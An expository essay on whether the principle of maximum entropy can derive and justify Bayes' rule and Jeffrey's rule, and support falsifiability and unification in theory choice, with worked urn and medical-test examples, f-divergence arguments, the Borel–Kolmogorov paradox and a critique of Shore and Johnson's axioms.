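# Can maximum entropy ground Bayes' rule, falsifiability and the choice of scientific theories?

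## The claims at issue and the concepts they use

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing probabilities when information is incomplete. Of all the assignments that agree with what a person knows, the rule selects the one that assumes the least beyond that knowledge. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed it in 1957 as a way to rebuild statistical mechanics, the physics of very large collections of particles, on a theory of inference. Bayesian inference, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is much older. It is a method for revising the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in. Physicists, statisticians and philosophers still dispute how the two fit together and how much of scientific method they can account for.

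One ambitious answer combines two claims. The first, a mathematical claim, is that maximum entropy yields Bayes' rule, the Bayesian method for revising beliefs, as a special case. The second is that applying Bayes' rule to whole scientific theories supports advice that people usually defend in other ways, namely to prefer theories that rule something out and theories that bring separate phenomena under one account. If both claims hold, a single principle underlies scientific method, and "prefer falsifiable theories" needs no separate defence. Few writers assert both claims in one place, and most defend only one.

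### Probability as degree of belief

For a Bayesian, a probability measures how strongly a person believes a statement, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. It need not be a frequency, so a physicist can assign a probability to general relativity even though there is only one universe in which to test it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces both the approach's formal apparatus for inductive logic and its test of rationality back to Bayes. "Dutch book" arguments illustrate the test by showing that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

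Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, introduce the subject with an urn of unknown composition, and a two-ball version keeps the arithmetic short. Each ball is red or white. A player who knows nothing else gives probability 1/3 to each of three hypotheses: no red balls, one, or two. This distribution is the prior. The player is about to draw one ball at random. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, so for a red ball the likelihoods are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the overall probability of drawing red is their average under the prior, 1/2. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H|E) for the probability of H on the supposition that E is true. Bayes' theorem is then

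P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E),

and for the hypothesis of two red balls it gives (1 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. One red ball gets 1/3, and no red balls gets 0.

The player can work all this out before touching the urn. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, label every term in the theorem "old" to make the point that "there has been no updating". The theorem is an identity that relates probabilities one person holds at one time, and it follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities.

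Now the player draws, and the ball is red. Bayes' rule, or conditioning, is the instruction to adopt the old conditional probability as the new unconditional one:

P_new(H) = P_old(H|E),

provided that the player has learned E and nothing else. The new distribution is the posterior. A stubborn player who sees the red ball and jumps to 0.9 for two red balls and 0.1 for one breaks no law of probability. The old beliefs were consistent and so are the new ones, and Bayes' theorem holds within each set. The mistake, if it is one, lies in the passage from the old set to the new. Caticha and Giffin accordingly call the rule a new assumption, an "extremely reasonable" one that still deserves examination. Alamino (2019), in *Falsifiability of Isolated Spacetime Regions*, also notes that the theorem has no sense of time in it while Bayesian inference does. A principle that delivered the rule would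 therefore supply a step that the bare calculus of probability leaves out.

To compare two theories, a Bayesian multiplies the ratio of their priors by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. Theories often have adjustable parameters, in which case each of those probabilities is an average over the parameters' possible values. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor, and the second link of the chain depends on it.

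The player in the urn example can calculate P(E) because the three hypotheses exhaust the possibilities. Physicists cannot, because they never have a complete list of theories. To complete it, they would have to add a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the theories so far formulated is true, and nobody knows what probability that hypothesis gives to any observation. Alamino (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Physical Theories*, sets this difficulty aside by fixing the number of theories under comparison, arguing that the concern is with theories "that we have, not ones that we still do not".

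### Entropy, relative entropy and constraints

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(P) = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the outcomes and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. The player's prior (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has entropy ln 3, about 1.099, which is the most that three outcomes allow. The posterior (0, 1/3, 2/3) has entropy 0.637. Complete certainty has entropy 0.

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution P departs from a prior Q:

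D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

The relative entropy from the player's prior to the posterior is (1/3) ln 1 + (2/3) ln 2, or 0.462. Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the distributions matters. The relative entropy from (0, 1/3, 2/3) back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is infinite, since the move would restore probability to a hypothesis that had none. Under Bayes' rule, likewise, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Relative entropy is one of the f-divergences, a large family of measures of change that have the form Σ q f(p/q) for some convex function f. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives relative entropy.

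The entropy of the posterior and its relative entropy to the prior add up to 0.637 + 0.462 = 1.099, which is ln 3 again. This happens whenever the prior is uniform. If each of n outcomes has q = 1/n, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(np) = ln n + Σ p ln p = ln n − H(P).

Since ln n is fixed, the distribution with the lowest relative entropy to a uniform prior also has the highest entropy. The general version of the principle is therefore to minimise relative entropy to whatever prior one has, and Jaynes's original version is the case where that prior is uniform. Caticha and Giffin maximise the negative of relative entropy, which is why the name "maximum entropy" covers both versions.

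The principle uses information in the form of constraints, which are conditions that the new distribution must meet. Suppose that the player draws no ball but learns from the firm that fills the urns that the expected number of red balls is 1.5. Every distribution of the form (a, 1/2 − 2a, 1/2 + a), with a between 0 and 1/4, meets this condition. Entropy is 0.693 at one extreme, (0, 1/2, 1/2), and 0.562 at the other, (1/4, 0, 3/4). It peaks between them at 0.901, where the distribution is about (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). In that distribution, each extra red ball multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 2.3, and this exponential pattern is typical of constraints on averages. The hypothesis of no red balls becomes less probable but remains possible, as it should, because an average of 1.5 doesn't exclude it.

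In a passage that Foley and Scharfenaker quote, Jaynes argued that a statement fixing a mean value can serve as a constraint but can't be conditioned on, because it describes a probability distribution, not an event. "The ball was red" describes an event, so a player can condition on it or write it as the constraint that the new probability of red must be 1.

### Who holds the first link

Jaynes initially used maximum entropy to set the prior and Bayes' theorem to update it with later data (*Prior Probabilities*, 1968). In one example, an impurity atom could occupy any of n sites in a crystal, and X-ray measurements gave 0.3 as the average of a certain function of its position. Jaynes used maximum entropy to turn that average into a distribution over the sites, then used Bayes' theorem to update the distribution with the number of neutrons the crystal reflected in a later experiment.

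In *The Relation of Bayesian and Maximum Entropy Methods* (1988), Jaynes called for "some kind of unification of our present principles". P. M. Williams had already published the mathematics for one in 1980, when he showed that conditioning is a special case of minimising relative entropy, and Jaynes pointed out that R. D. Rosenkrantz had noted the same fact in 1977. Caticha and Giffin rederived the result by writing observed data as a constraint, and they presented maximum entropy as the general theory of updating, with Bayes' rule as a special case.

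Foley and Scharfenaker instead start from Bayes' theorem and derive maximum entropy from it, using a prior that favours high-entropy distributions. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) derives both from a modified version of Jaynes's axioms for plausible reasoning, so neither depends on the other. The notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) are more critical, treating the maximum entropy principle as a useful shortcut for certain large-sample calculations but rejecting it as a general logic of induction.

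### Hume's problem and Popper's proposal

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The classic doubt about it comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, writing in 1739 and 1748. Bread has nourished people so far, and Hume asked what justifies expecting the next loaf to do the same. Logic alone doesn't, because there is no contradiction in the next loaf poisoning everybody. Past experience justifies it only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past, which is the assumption that needed support. Moving from certainty to probability doesn't obviously help either, since calling the next loaf "probably" safe still treats past cases as a guide to new ones.

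Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that science does without induction. In 1934 he proposed falsifiability as the criterion for a scientific theory, meaning that the theory must rule out at least one possible observation. Newtonian physics, in an example from Alamino's 2019 paper, forbids certain failures of energy conservation. One unambiguous failure would refute the theory, but a thousand experiments in which energy is conserved don't prove it. D'Agostini, in *From Observations to Hypotheses*, describes this as proof by contradiction extended from logic to experiment. On Popper's account, scientists guess and then try hard to refute their guesses, but surviving these attempts doesn't make a theory probable. Being falsifiable doesn't make a theory good either, since a theory can be scientific and wrong, as *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) points out.

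### Who holds the second link

Bayesians claim to recover Popper's rule from the inductive reasoning that Popper rejected. Nemenman (2015), in *Time to Quantify Falsifiability*, maintains that physicists need not require falsifiability, because it "follows directly from statistical principles". The probabilities that a theory gives to all possible data sets must add up to 1, so a theory that forbids some of them has more probability left for the rest. If the data then fall where it predicted, it gains on a theory that allows everything. The result is a preference between rival theories that comes in degrees and depends on the data, whereas Popper proposed a condition that a theory must meet to count as science.

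Myrvold treats unification similarly in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*. On this account, evidence gives extra support to a theory that makes one phenomenon informative about another, so the priors don't have to favor unified theories.

Neither argument needs maximum entropy. Nemenman never mentions it, and both arguments would work just as well for a Bayesian who accepted conditioning on other grounds, such as Dutch book arguments. Alamino comes closer to accepting the whole chain. The 2010 paper makes Bayes' theorem the central principle of a formal scientific method. The 2019 paper restates falsifiability in terms of likelihoods and describes Bayes' rule as a consequence of the "more fundamental Principle of Maximum Entropy".

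### What "ground" could mean

Whether maximum entropy can ground Bayes' rule depends on what grounding is, and the word has at least three uses in this dispute.

Grounding can mean derivation, in the sense that Bayes' rule is a special case of maximum entropy. Mathematicians can settle this by proof, but it's a weak relation. Bayes' rule is also a special case of the principle "condition on any event you learn, and otherwise change nothing", and nobody would think that makes the rule better founded. Foley and Scharfenaker's reversal of the order suggests that derivation can also run both ways.

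Grounding Bayes' rule can mean justifying it, so that the maximum entropy principle gives someone who doubts the rule a reason to accept it. That takes premises which the doubter finds easier to believe than the rule itself. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, acknowledges that "entropic inference is designed to include Bayesian inference as a special case". Under one of the design criteria, the reasoner leaves probabilities within a region unchanged when the new information concerns only what lies outside it. Caticha observes that this criterion covers more than conditioning does. Even so, it is very close to the rule disputed by the stubborn player at the urn, who revised those same probabilities after seeing a red ball.

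It can also mean explaining why people who follow the rule tend to end up with accurate beliefs. Such an explanation has to describe the world as well as the reasoner. Caticha doesn't offer one, and claims only that the method works as designed and, when used properly, leads to empirically adequate models. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* offers one for the entropy principle in a restricted setting. If we repeatedly draw very large samples from a uniform distribution and discard every sample that lacks a given average, the frequencies in nearly all the remaining samples lie close to the maximum entropy distribution. This explains why the principle succeeds when the sample is large and the source really is uniform. It gives no reason to expect success when a scientist has only one universe and doesn't know how its laws came about, which is the case where Hume's question is hardest.

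## Deriving Bayes' rule: learning that an event has occurred

Bayes' rule deals with the simplest kind of learning, in which a person becomes certain that an event has occurred. Its derivation from maximum entropy starts from a joint prior, a distribution over every combination of hypothesis and possible observation. The prior must cover observations as well as hypotheses because, as Caticha points out, the reasoner doesn't know the data in advance either.

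Suppose a doctor tests a patient for an infection. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient has the infection and E the event that the test is positive. The doctor gives H a prior probability of 0.2, and believes the test is positive for 90% of people with the infection and 30% of people without it. These figures give probabilities of 0.18 for infection with a positive test, 0.02 for infection with a negative test, 0.24 for no infection with a positive test, and 0.56 for no infection with a negative test. The prior probability of a positive test is therefore 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42.

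### From a constraint to a rule

The test is positive, so the new distribution must give E a probability of 1. Many distributions satisfy this constraint, because it doesn't specify how that probability divides between H and not-H. The doctor could raise the probability of H to 0.9 or leave it at 0.2. Of these distributions, the maximum entropy principle selects the one with the lowest relative entropy to the prior.

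Call the joint prior Q and a candidate P. Since P gives no probability to a negative test, only the combinations with a positive test contribute to the sum. For each hypothesis h, the prior probability of that combination is Q(E) Q(h|E), so

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) ln [P(h) / (Q(E) Q(h|E))]

= ln(1/Q(E)) + Σ P(h) ln [P(h) / Q(h|E)].

The first term is the same for every candidate distribution. The second is the relative entropy of the new distribution over hypotheses with respect to the old distribution conditioned on E, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The minimum is therefore at P(h) = Q(h|E), which is Bayes' rule.

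Caticha and Giffin derive the same result with Lagrange multipliers, the standard device for minimising a quantity under constraints. They need one multiplier for each value the data could have taken. The new joint probability is the old one times a factor that depends only on the data. This factor is zero for every value that didn't occur. For the value that did, it is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypotheses keep their old ratios. In the doctor's case, 0.18 and 0.24 are both multiplied by 1/0.42, and the odds of infection stay at 3 to 4.

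| | Joint prior | E certain, Bayes' rule | E certain, H left at 0.2 | E raised to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and E | 0.18 | 0.429 | 0.2 | 0.300 |
| H and not-E | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| not-H and E | 0.24 | 0.571 | 0.8 | 0.400 |
| not-H and not-E | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.290 |
| Total for H | 0.2 | 0.429 | 0.2 | 0.310 |
| Relative entropy to the prior | 0 | 0.868 | 0.984 | 0.160 |

The last row is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Conditioning changes the distribution by ln(1/0.42), or 0.868 nats, and no other distribution that makes E certain is closer to the old one. Keeping the probability of H at 0.2 produces a larger change, 0.984 nats, even though H itself stays the same. The doctor then has to multiply the probability of H with E by 1.11 and that of not-H with E by 3.33, which changes the odds between them.

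### Evidence that falls short of certainty

The last column of the table covers a doctor who sees a faint line on the test strip and concludes only that the test is positive with probability 0.7. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which averages the old conditional probabilities using the new probabilities of the evidence:

P_new(H) = P_new(E) P_old(H|E) + P_new(not-E) P_old(H|not-E).

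In this example, the result is 0.7 × 0.429 + 0.3 × 0.034, or about 0.310. When the new probability of not-E is zero, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

Jeffrey's rule also follows from minimising relative entropy. The relative entropy between two joint distributions equals the relative entropy between their distributions over the data plus the average relative entropy between their conditional distributions over the hypotheses. The evidence fixes the first term. The second term is zero if the reasoner keeps every conditional probability unchanged, as Jeffrey's rule prescribes. *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections* (2014) credits Williams with the first derivation of both rules by this method. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) cites an earlier observation that May made about Jeffrey's rule in 1976.

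*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* nevertheless rejects the idea that Jeffrey's rule is merely a special case of maximum entropy. Jeffrey intended the rule for people who have judged that the conditional probabilities still hold. Minimising relative entropy skips that judgement, and Diaconis and Zabell called the result "mechanical updating". Suppose that a medicine which doctors prescribe mainly for this infection also makes test lines faint. The faintness is then evidence of infection in its own right, and the old conditional probabilities no longer apply. If the only constraint is that E has probability 0.7, the minimisation still returns 0.310. Caticha answers complaints of this type by saying that the method shouldn't be blamed for failing to use information that nobody supplied. That is fair, but the doctor must still judge whether the conditional probabilities hold before writing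 down the constraint. *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* puts more weight on another argument, that the natural extension of Jeffrey's rule to evidence that sets only lower bounds on the new probabilities need not minimise relative entropy.

The doctor could instead use a rule due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which treats 0.7 and 0.3 as likelihoods, the probabilities of such a faint line given a positive and a negative test. Ordinary conditioning on the faint line then gives H a probability of 0.282 and raises the probability of E only to 0.628. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) proves that Jeffrey's rule reduces the divergence between the evidence and what the reasoner's beliefs predict, whereas Pearl's rule raises the expected value of the evidence under those beliefs. Neither rule is guaranteed to do what the other does. So a doctor who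 wants to use maximum entropy must first decide whether 0.7 is the new probability of a positive test, with the old opinion already included, or a measure of how strongly the line favours one result.

### How much depends on entropy

Relative entropy is one of the f-divergences, and nearly all of them give the same answer when we learn that an event has occurred. The proof uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function over several values is at least as large as the function of their average. If the function is strictly convex, the two are equal only when all the values are the same.

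Let f be strictly convex with f(0) finite, and suppose for simplicity that every combination has a positive prior probability. Take any candidate P that makes E certain. The combinations with a negative test contribute Q(not-E) f(0), which is the same for every candidate. Each of the others contributes Q(h,E) f(P(h)/Q(h,E)), where Q(h,E) is the prior probability of h together with E. If we weight the ratios P(h)/Q(h,E) by Q(h|E), their average is 1/Q(E). Jensen's inequality then gives

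Σ Q(h,E) f(P(h)/Q(h,E)) ≥ Q(E) f(1/Q(E)),

with equality only if every ratio is 1/Q(E). That happens when P(h) = Q(h,E)/Q(E), which is Q(h|E) again.

The doctor can check this with two other measures. With f(t) = (t − 1)², conditioning gives a value of 1.381, and leaving the probability of H at 0.2 gives 1.889. With f(t) = (√t − 1)², the values are 0.704 and 0.744. Both measures are still smallest when H has probability 0.429. Applying the same argument separately to the positive and negative results yields Jeffrey's rule.

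The condition on f(0) excludes functions such as f(t) = −ln t, which gives relative entropy with the two distributions swapped. With such a function, every candidate that rules out a negative test has infinite divergence from the prior, so minimising the divergence can't single one out. The result still approaches conditioning if the doctor gives a negative test a small probability and lets it shrink to zero.

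Some measures of change disagree with Bayes' rule. If the doctor minimises the sum of squared differences between old and new probabilities, both combinations with a positive test gain the same amount, 0.29, and the probability of H becomes 0.47. This measure compares probabilities by subtraction, whereas an f-divergence compares them by ratio. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) proves a converse to the Jensen argument by showing that, among measures that add up a separate contribution from each outcome, the f-divergences are exactly the ones compatible with conditioning.

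Anyone who accepts Bayes' rule therefore has a reason to measure change by an f-divergence, but no reason yet to prefer relative entropy to other f-divergences. Singling out relative entropy takes a further requirement, such as the one in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) that the measured changes to independent systems add up. Conversely, deriving Bayes' rule doesn't require choosing entropy first, only changing the joint prior as little as possible, with change measured by ratios.

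### Whether the derivation is circular

The joint prior already determines the posterior, through the ratio of two of its entries, 0.18 and 0.24. Caticha acknowledges this by calling the likelihood function "an integral part of the prior distribution". The minimisation adds a reason to adopt the old conditional probability as the new unconditional one, which the table alone doesn't provide. But it supplies neither the numbers nor the belief that the test behaves as the doctor thinks.

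Translating data into a constraint raises a harder problem. The doctor turns "the test was positive" into "the new probability of E is 1" and adds no other constraint. Suppose a stubborn colleague adds a second constraint, that the probability of H must stay at 0.2. Only one distribution now satisfies both constraints, so the maximum entropy principle selects it, with a relative entropy to the prior of 0.984 nats. Nothing in the minimisation identifies the second constraint as illegitimate. Caticha holds that accepting arbitrary constraints indiscriminately isn't rational. The reasoner therefore has to exercise judgement before accepting one, but that judgement is what someone who doubts Bayes' rule disputes.

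The derivation may also be circular, because the arguments for using relative entropy may already assume Bayes' rule. As the previous section noted, one of Caticha's design criteria already covers conditioning. The economist Alexis Akira Toda argues in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* that one of Shore and Johnson's axioms, the best-known axioms for maximum entropy, implicitly uses Bayes' rule.

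Defenders can concede much of this, because their aim was more modest. Caticha and Giffin call their purpose in this part of the work "mostly pedagogical". They wanted to show that two methods people had seen as rivals never conflict, and the derivation succeeds in showing this. They also make the stronger claim that the principle can handle problems that Bayes' rule can't. In *Maximum Entropy*, Giffin (2008) updates on observed data and a known average in one step, and maintains that neither Bayes' rule nor Jaynes's original method can do this alone. The new probability of each hypothesis is then proportional to its prior, times its likelihood, times an exponential factor that enforces the average.

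Foley and Scharfenaker also combine data with averages, but they put the average into their entropy-favouring prior and the observations into the likelihood, and they can let the average hold only approximately. So combining the two is a real advantage over conditioning alone, but it doesn't settle whether maximum entropy or Bayes' rule is more basic.

### Other routes to the rule

In 1988 the statistician Arnold Zellner derived Bayes' rule without any constraint, by treating inference as information processing. The inputs are the prior and the likelihood, and the outputs are a new distribution and the overall probability of the data. Zellner measured the information in each by its average negative logarithm under the new distribution, and looked for a rule that makes total input information equal total output information. Only Bayes' rule does this, because under any other rule the input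 exceeds the output by the relative entropy of the new distribution to the Bayesian posterior.

For a doctor who leaves H at 0.2, the input is 1.485 nats and the output is 1.368. The shortfall of 0.117 equals the gap between 0.984 and 0.868 in the table, up to rounding. Foley and Scharfenaker list Zellner among those who make Bayes' theorem a special case of maximum entropy, whereas Toda finds the connection unclear and Zellner's definition of information "somewhat arbitrary". As the example illustrates, Zellner's argument and the maximum entropy argument minimise the same quantity up to a constant. But they rest on different assumptions, and Toda's objection to Zellner's definition still applies.

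Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) develop that complaint in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*. They argue that the quantity Zellner's rule conserves is a chosen numerical measure of information. Since the shortfall can never be negative, no rule can create information by this measure, although Zellner had suggested that some might. A doctor who jumps to 0.9 after a positive test would count as losing 0.493 nats, even if the patient is infected and 0.9 is closer to the truth.

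They rebuild the argument with possibility functions, which give the most plausible hypothesis the value 1 and less plausible ones lower values. To update, they multiply each hypothesis's prior value by its likelihood, then divide the results by the largest. If the doctor starts with 0.25 for infection and 1 for no infection, a positive test changes these values to 0.75 and 1, the same 3 to 4 ratio as in the earlier argument. Losing information and creating it are now separate errors, and only the Bayesian update avoids both. Updating to 1 and 1 would lose information, and updating to 0.5 and 1 would create it.

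This version still depends on two choices. The first is how to combine independent sources. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif use multiplication, and they note that taking the minimum instead would lead to a different rule. The second is how strongly the evidence should count. Raising the likelihood to any power gives an update that conserves information equally well, so a reasoner must choose the first power on other grounds. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif also derive the same family of updates from axioms about coherent updating, which leave the power free too.

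Toda begins with the information gained when the probability of a proposition moves from p to q. The gain must not depend on the units of plausibility, so only the ratio q/p matters. It also must not depend on the intermediate steps, which, together with smoothness, makes it proportional to the logarithm of q/p. The reasoner then minimizes the average gain, weighted by the new probabilities. That average is relative entropy, so Bayes' rule follows as before. By the Jensen argument, however, the logarithm is not needed at this stage. Dependence on the ratio already makes the average an f-divergence, provided that the resulting f is strictly convex and finite at zero. A doubter would resist Toda's premise that the reasoner must be "maximally conservative". Toda defends it by saying that someone willing to revise a prior radically should not have adopted that prior.

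Two other arguments appeal to things that a doubter may already care about. A diachronic Dutch book spreads its losing bets over time, so that it tests changes of belief. Suppose the doctor plans to leave H at 0.2 after a positive test, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the test, the bookmaker sells the doctor two tickets at prices the doctor considers fair:

- for $42.86, a ticket that pays $100 if the patient has the infection, with a full refund if the test is negative;
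- for $9.60, a ticket that pays $22.86 if the test is positive.

If the test is negative, the doctor gets the refund and loses the $9.60 paid for the second ticket. If it is positive, the doctor values the first ticket at only $20 and sells it back at that price, losing $22.86. The second ticket pays $22.86, which offsets that loss, so the doctor is again down $9.60. A doctor who planned to condition would still value the first ticket at $42.86 after a positive test, and the scheme would fail.

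However, the bookmaker has to know the plan in advance. If the agent has no plan and simply adopts a new opinion after the test, the bookmaker can't tell which tickets to sell. Critics add that in some circumstances a bookmaker can guarantee a profit no matter how the agent's beliefs change, so the threat of a loss can't single out one way of changing them in those circumstances.

The philosophers Leitgeb and Pettigrew, in *The Consequences of Minimizing Inaccuracy*, argue from accuracy instead of money. In a simple version of such an argument, the doctor chooses in advance what probability x to give H if the test is positive. The penalty is (1 − x)² if the patient has the infection and x² if not. Under the joint prior, the expected penalty from positive tests is 0.18(1 − x)² + 0.24x². It is lowest, at 0.103, when x is 0.429, the value that conditioning gives, and it rises to 0.125 when x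 is 0.2. The doctor therefore expects conditioning to be the most accurate plan.

This argument comes closer to a justification than the entropy derivation does, because a doubter can value accuracy without having any view about minimal change. But the expectation is calculated from the doctor's own joint prior. If the test is in fact positive for 60% of people without the infection, and the other figures are right, only 27% of patients with positive tests have the infection, but the doctor who conditions will still say 43%. The argument supports a plan for people with given beliefs, but it can't show that those beliefs will lead them to the truth.

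### Evidence that had probability zero

The relative entropy of the conditioned distribution to the prior, ln(1/Q(E)), grows without limit as the evidence becomes less probable. It is 6.9 nats for an event with a prior probability of one in a thousand. If the event's prior probability is zero, every distribution that makes it certain has infinite relative entropy to the prior, and the principle can't rank them. Caticha considers the infinite value appropriate, because assigning something zero prior probability is a serious commitment that no data can reverse. That is reasonable for possibilities that a person has deliberately excluded. But any exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a length, also has probability zero under a smooth prior, even though nobody has excluded it.

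For exact measurements, textbooks replace the ratio of probabilities with a ratio of probability densities. Caticha and Giffin derive the same formula by writing the observation as an infinitely narrow spike. Their calculation is formal, since relative entropy is infinite for every candidate that satisfies this constraint. The textbook formula's answer can also depend on how one describes the evidence, a problem known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

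Take two independent quantities, X1 and X2, each with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone learns that they are equal. What should that person now believe about X1? One way to describe the evidence is that the difference X1 − X2 is 0, and the formula then gives the density

exp(−x²)/√π.

Another is that the ratio X1/X2 is 1, which gives

|x| exp(−x²).

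The first density is highest at x = 0, where the second is zero. The probability that X1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.52 under the first description and 0.22 under the second. Yet the two descriptions describe the same event, except for the case where both quantities are zero, which does not affect the probabilities.

Replacing exact equality with near-equality explains the conflict. On a graph of X1 against X2, the points where the difference is nearly 0 form a strip of constant width around the diagonal. The points where the ratio is nearly 1 form a double wedge that narrows to a point at the origin. The wedge contains few points near zero, so small values of X1 become improbable. Both regions shrink to the diagonal as the approximation tightens, but they produce different limiting distributions.

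Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025, revised 2026), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, propose that the reasoner specify a metric, a definition of distance between points, along with the prior. Their constraint requires the average squared distance from the event to be at most some small number. Because this doesn't require the event to be certain, the relative entropy stays finite and has a unique minimiser. This is the prior density times exp(−a d²), normalised, where d is the distance to the event and the constraint fixes the constant a. (They cap the distance at a large value for technical reasons, which doesn't affect the result.) As the permitted distance shrinks to zero, a grows without limit and the distribution concentrates on the event. They prove that this limit, where it exists, is unique for a given metric and agrees with ordinary conditioning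 when the event has positive probability.

The method gives the first density with ordinary distance on the graph of X1 against X2, and a different density with distance on a graph of X1 against the ratio. Trésor and Lukashchuk acknowledge that the reasoner has to choose the metric, and they suggest choosing the one that matches the measuring instrument. In their example, an object lies at an unknown point on the globe, with a uniform prior, and someone learns its meridian. The probability that the object lies within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/3 if the instrument's error is proportional to distance on the Earth's surface, and 1/2 if the error is proportional to distance on a printed chart.

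They also tested what happens when an analyst uses the wrong metric. They simulated a rotating object, with 2,000 trials at each noise level, and counted how often the true angle fell inside the analyst's 90% interval. The intervals had the right coverage only when the analyst's metric matched the simulated instrument. When it didn't, the discrepancy in coverage grew with the noise.

The answer here depends mainly on the metric. Trésor and Lukashchuk's comparison of methods includes an earlier proposal by Mosegaard and Tarantola, who condition on all points within a small distance of the event and then let the distance shrink. Given a metric, that method also produces a unique answer, without using entropy. Maximum entropy adds a smooth density at every stage, which makes the answer easier to compute.

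When nobody knows the right metric, data may help choose one. Trésor and Lukashchuk tried this with ancient rocks that record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. Some of the rocks carry two overlapping magnetisations, which confine the direction to a great circle, and this event has probability zero. At 7 of the 11 sites, metrics consistent with the geometry of the sphere predicted held-out measurements better than the textbook formula, but the average improvement was small.

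## Shore and Johnson's axioms: why this measure of change and no other

Conditioning doesn't determine which f-divergence to use, but the choice matters for other kinds of information, such as averages. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson argued for relative entropy without relying on what entropy means. They set out four axioms for any procedure that takes a prior and a set of constraints and returns a new distribution, and argued that only minimising relative entropy satisfies all four.

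### The four axioms

*Uniqueness* requires the procedure to return a single answer. Some measures of change violate this axiom. Suppose the doctor in the previous section measures change by adding up the absolute differences between old and new probabilities. After a positive test, every probability of infection from 0.18 to 0.76 gives the same total, 1.16, so the doctor still doesn't know which one to adopt.

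*Invariance* requires that the answer not depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem. Suppose we know only that the side of a square tile is between 0 and 2 metres. Maximising plain entropy over the side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is shorter than 1 metre. Maximising it over the area, which lies between 0 and 4 square metres, gives 1/4. Relative entropy avoids this because it depends on the ratio of the new density to the prior density. Changing from length to area multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. For a finite list of outcomes, the axiom requires only that relabelling the outcomes relabels their probabilities in the same way.

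*System independence* requires that we get the same result whether we treat independent systems separately or together. Suppose a player has two urns from different suppliers. Each urn holds one ball, which is red or white, and the player gives each of the four colour combinations a probability of 1/4. Each supplier then reports that its ball is red with probability 0.7. The player can update the urns one at a time or update the four combinations together, and both methods should lead to the same beliefs.

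*Subset independence* is a similar requirement for parts of a single system. Someone has lost a key and gives probability 0.2 to each of five places, the kitchen and bedroom of a house and three places in a car. They then learn that, if the key is in the house, it is three times as likely to be in the kitchen as in the bedroom. If they update only the probabilities conditional on the key being in the house, these change from 0.5 each to 0.75 for the kitchen and 0.25 for the bedroom. Updating all five places at once should give the same conditional probabilities for the house, and should leave the three places in the car equally likely if the key is there.

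### How the axioms narrow the choice

The physicist John Skilling showed how to argue from such axioms by elimination. If one measure of change suits every problem, it must suit simple problems whose answers we already know. Each of these problems rules out any measure that gives the wrong answer. Caticha and Giffin, who use this method, acknowledge that the known answers might conflict, in which case no universal measure exists.

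They begin with Caticha's criterion, related to subset independence, that information from outside a region leaves the conditional probabilities within it unchanged. This makes the measure a sum of contributions, one from each outcome. Coordinate invariance then makes each contribution depend on the ratio of the new probability p to some reference distribution q. If there is no new information, beliefs should not change, so q must be the prior. The measure is therefore an f-divergence, Σ q f(p/q).

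Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, conceded that their original axioms did not imply the principle for finite lists of outcomes. They repaired the argument by adding an axiom that the posterior equals the prior if the new information is consistent with the prior.

System independence has to do the rest. Suppose two systems have independent priors, and the player learns an average for each. Minimising Σ q f(p/q) over joint distributions gives the condition

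f′(p/q) = constant + (a term for system 1) + (a term for system 2).

The answer keeps the systems independent only if p/q is a product of one ratio for each system. So f′ must turn products into sums, and logarithms are the only smooth functions that do this. Integrating gives f(t) = t ln t, apart from terms that don't affect the ranking, so the measure is relative entropy.

### The family that survives

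This last step assumes that a search through all joint distributions, including correlated ones, must return an independent one. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (first published in 1995), Uffink (1997) argued that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. Uffink showed that other rules, which maximise measures called Rényi entropies, also meet the reasonable part of the axioms. The physicist S. N. Karbelkar had made a related criticism in 1986.

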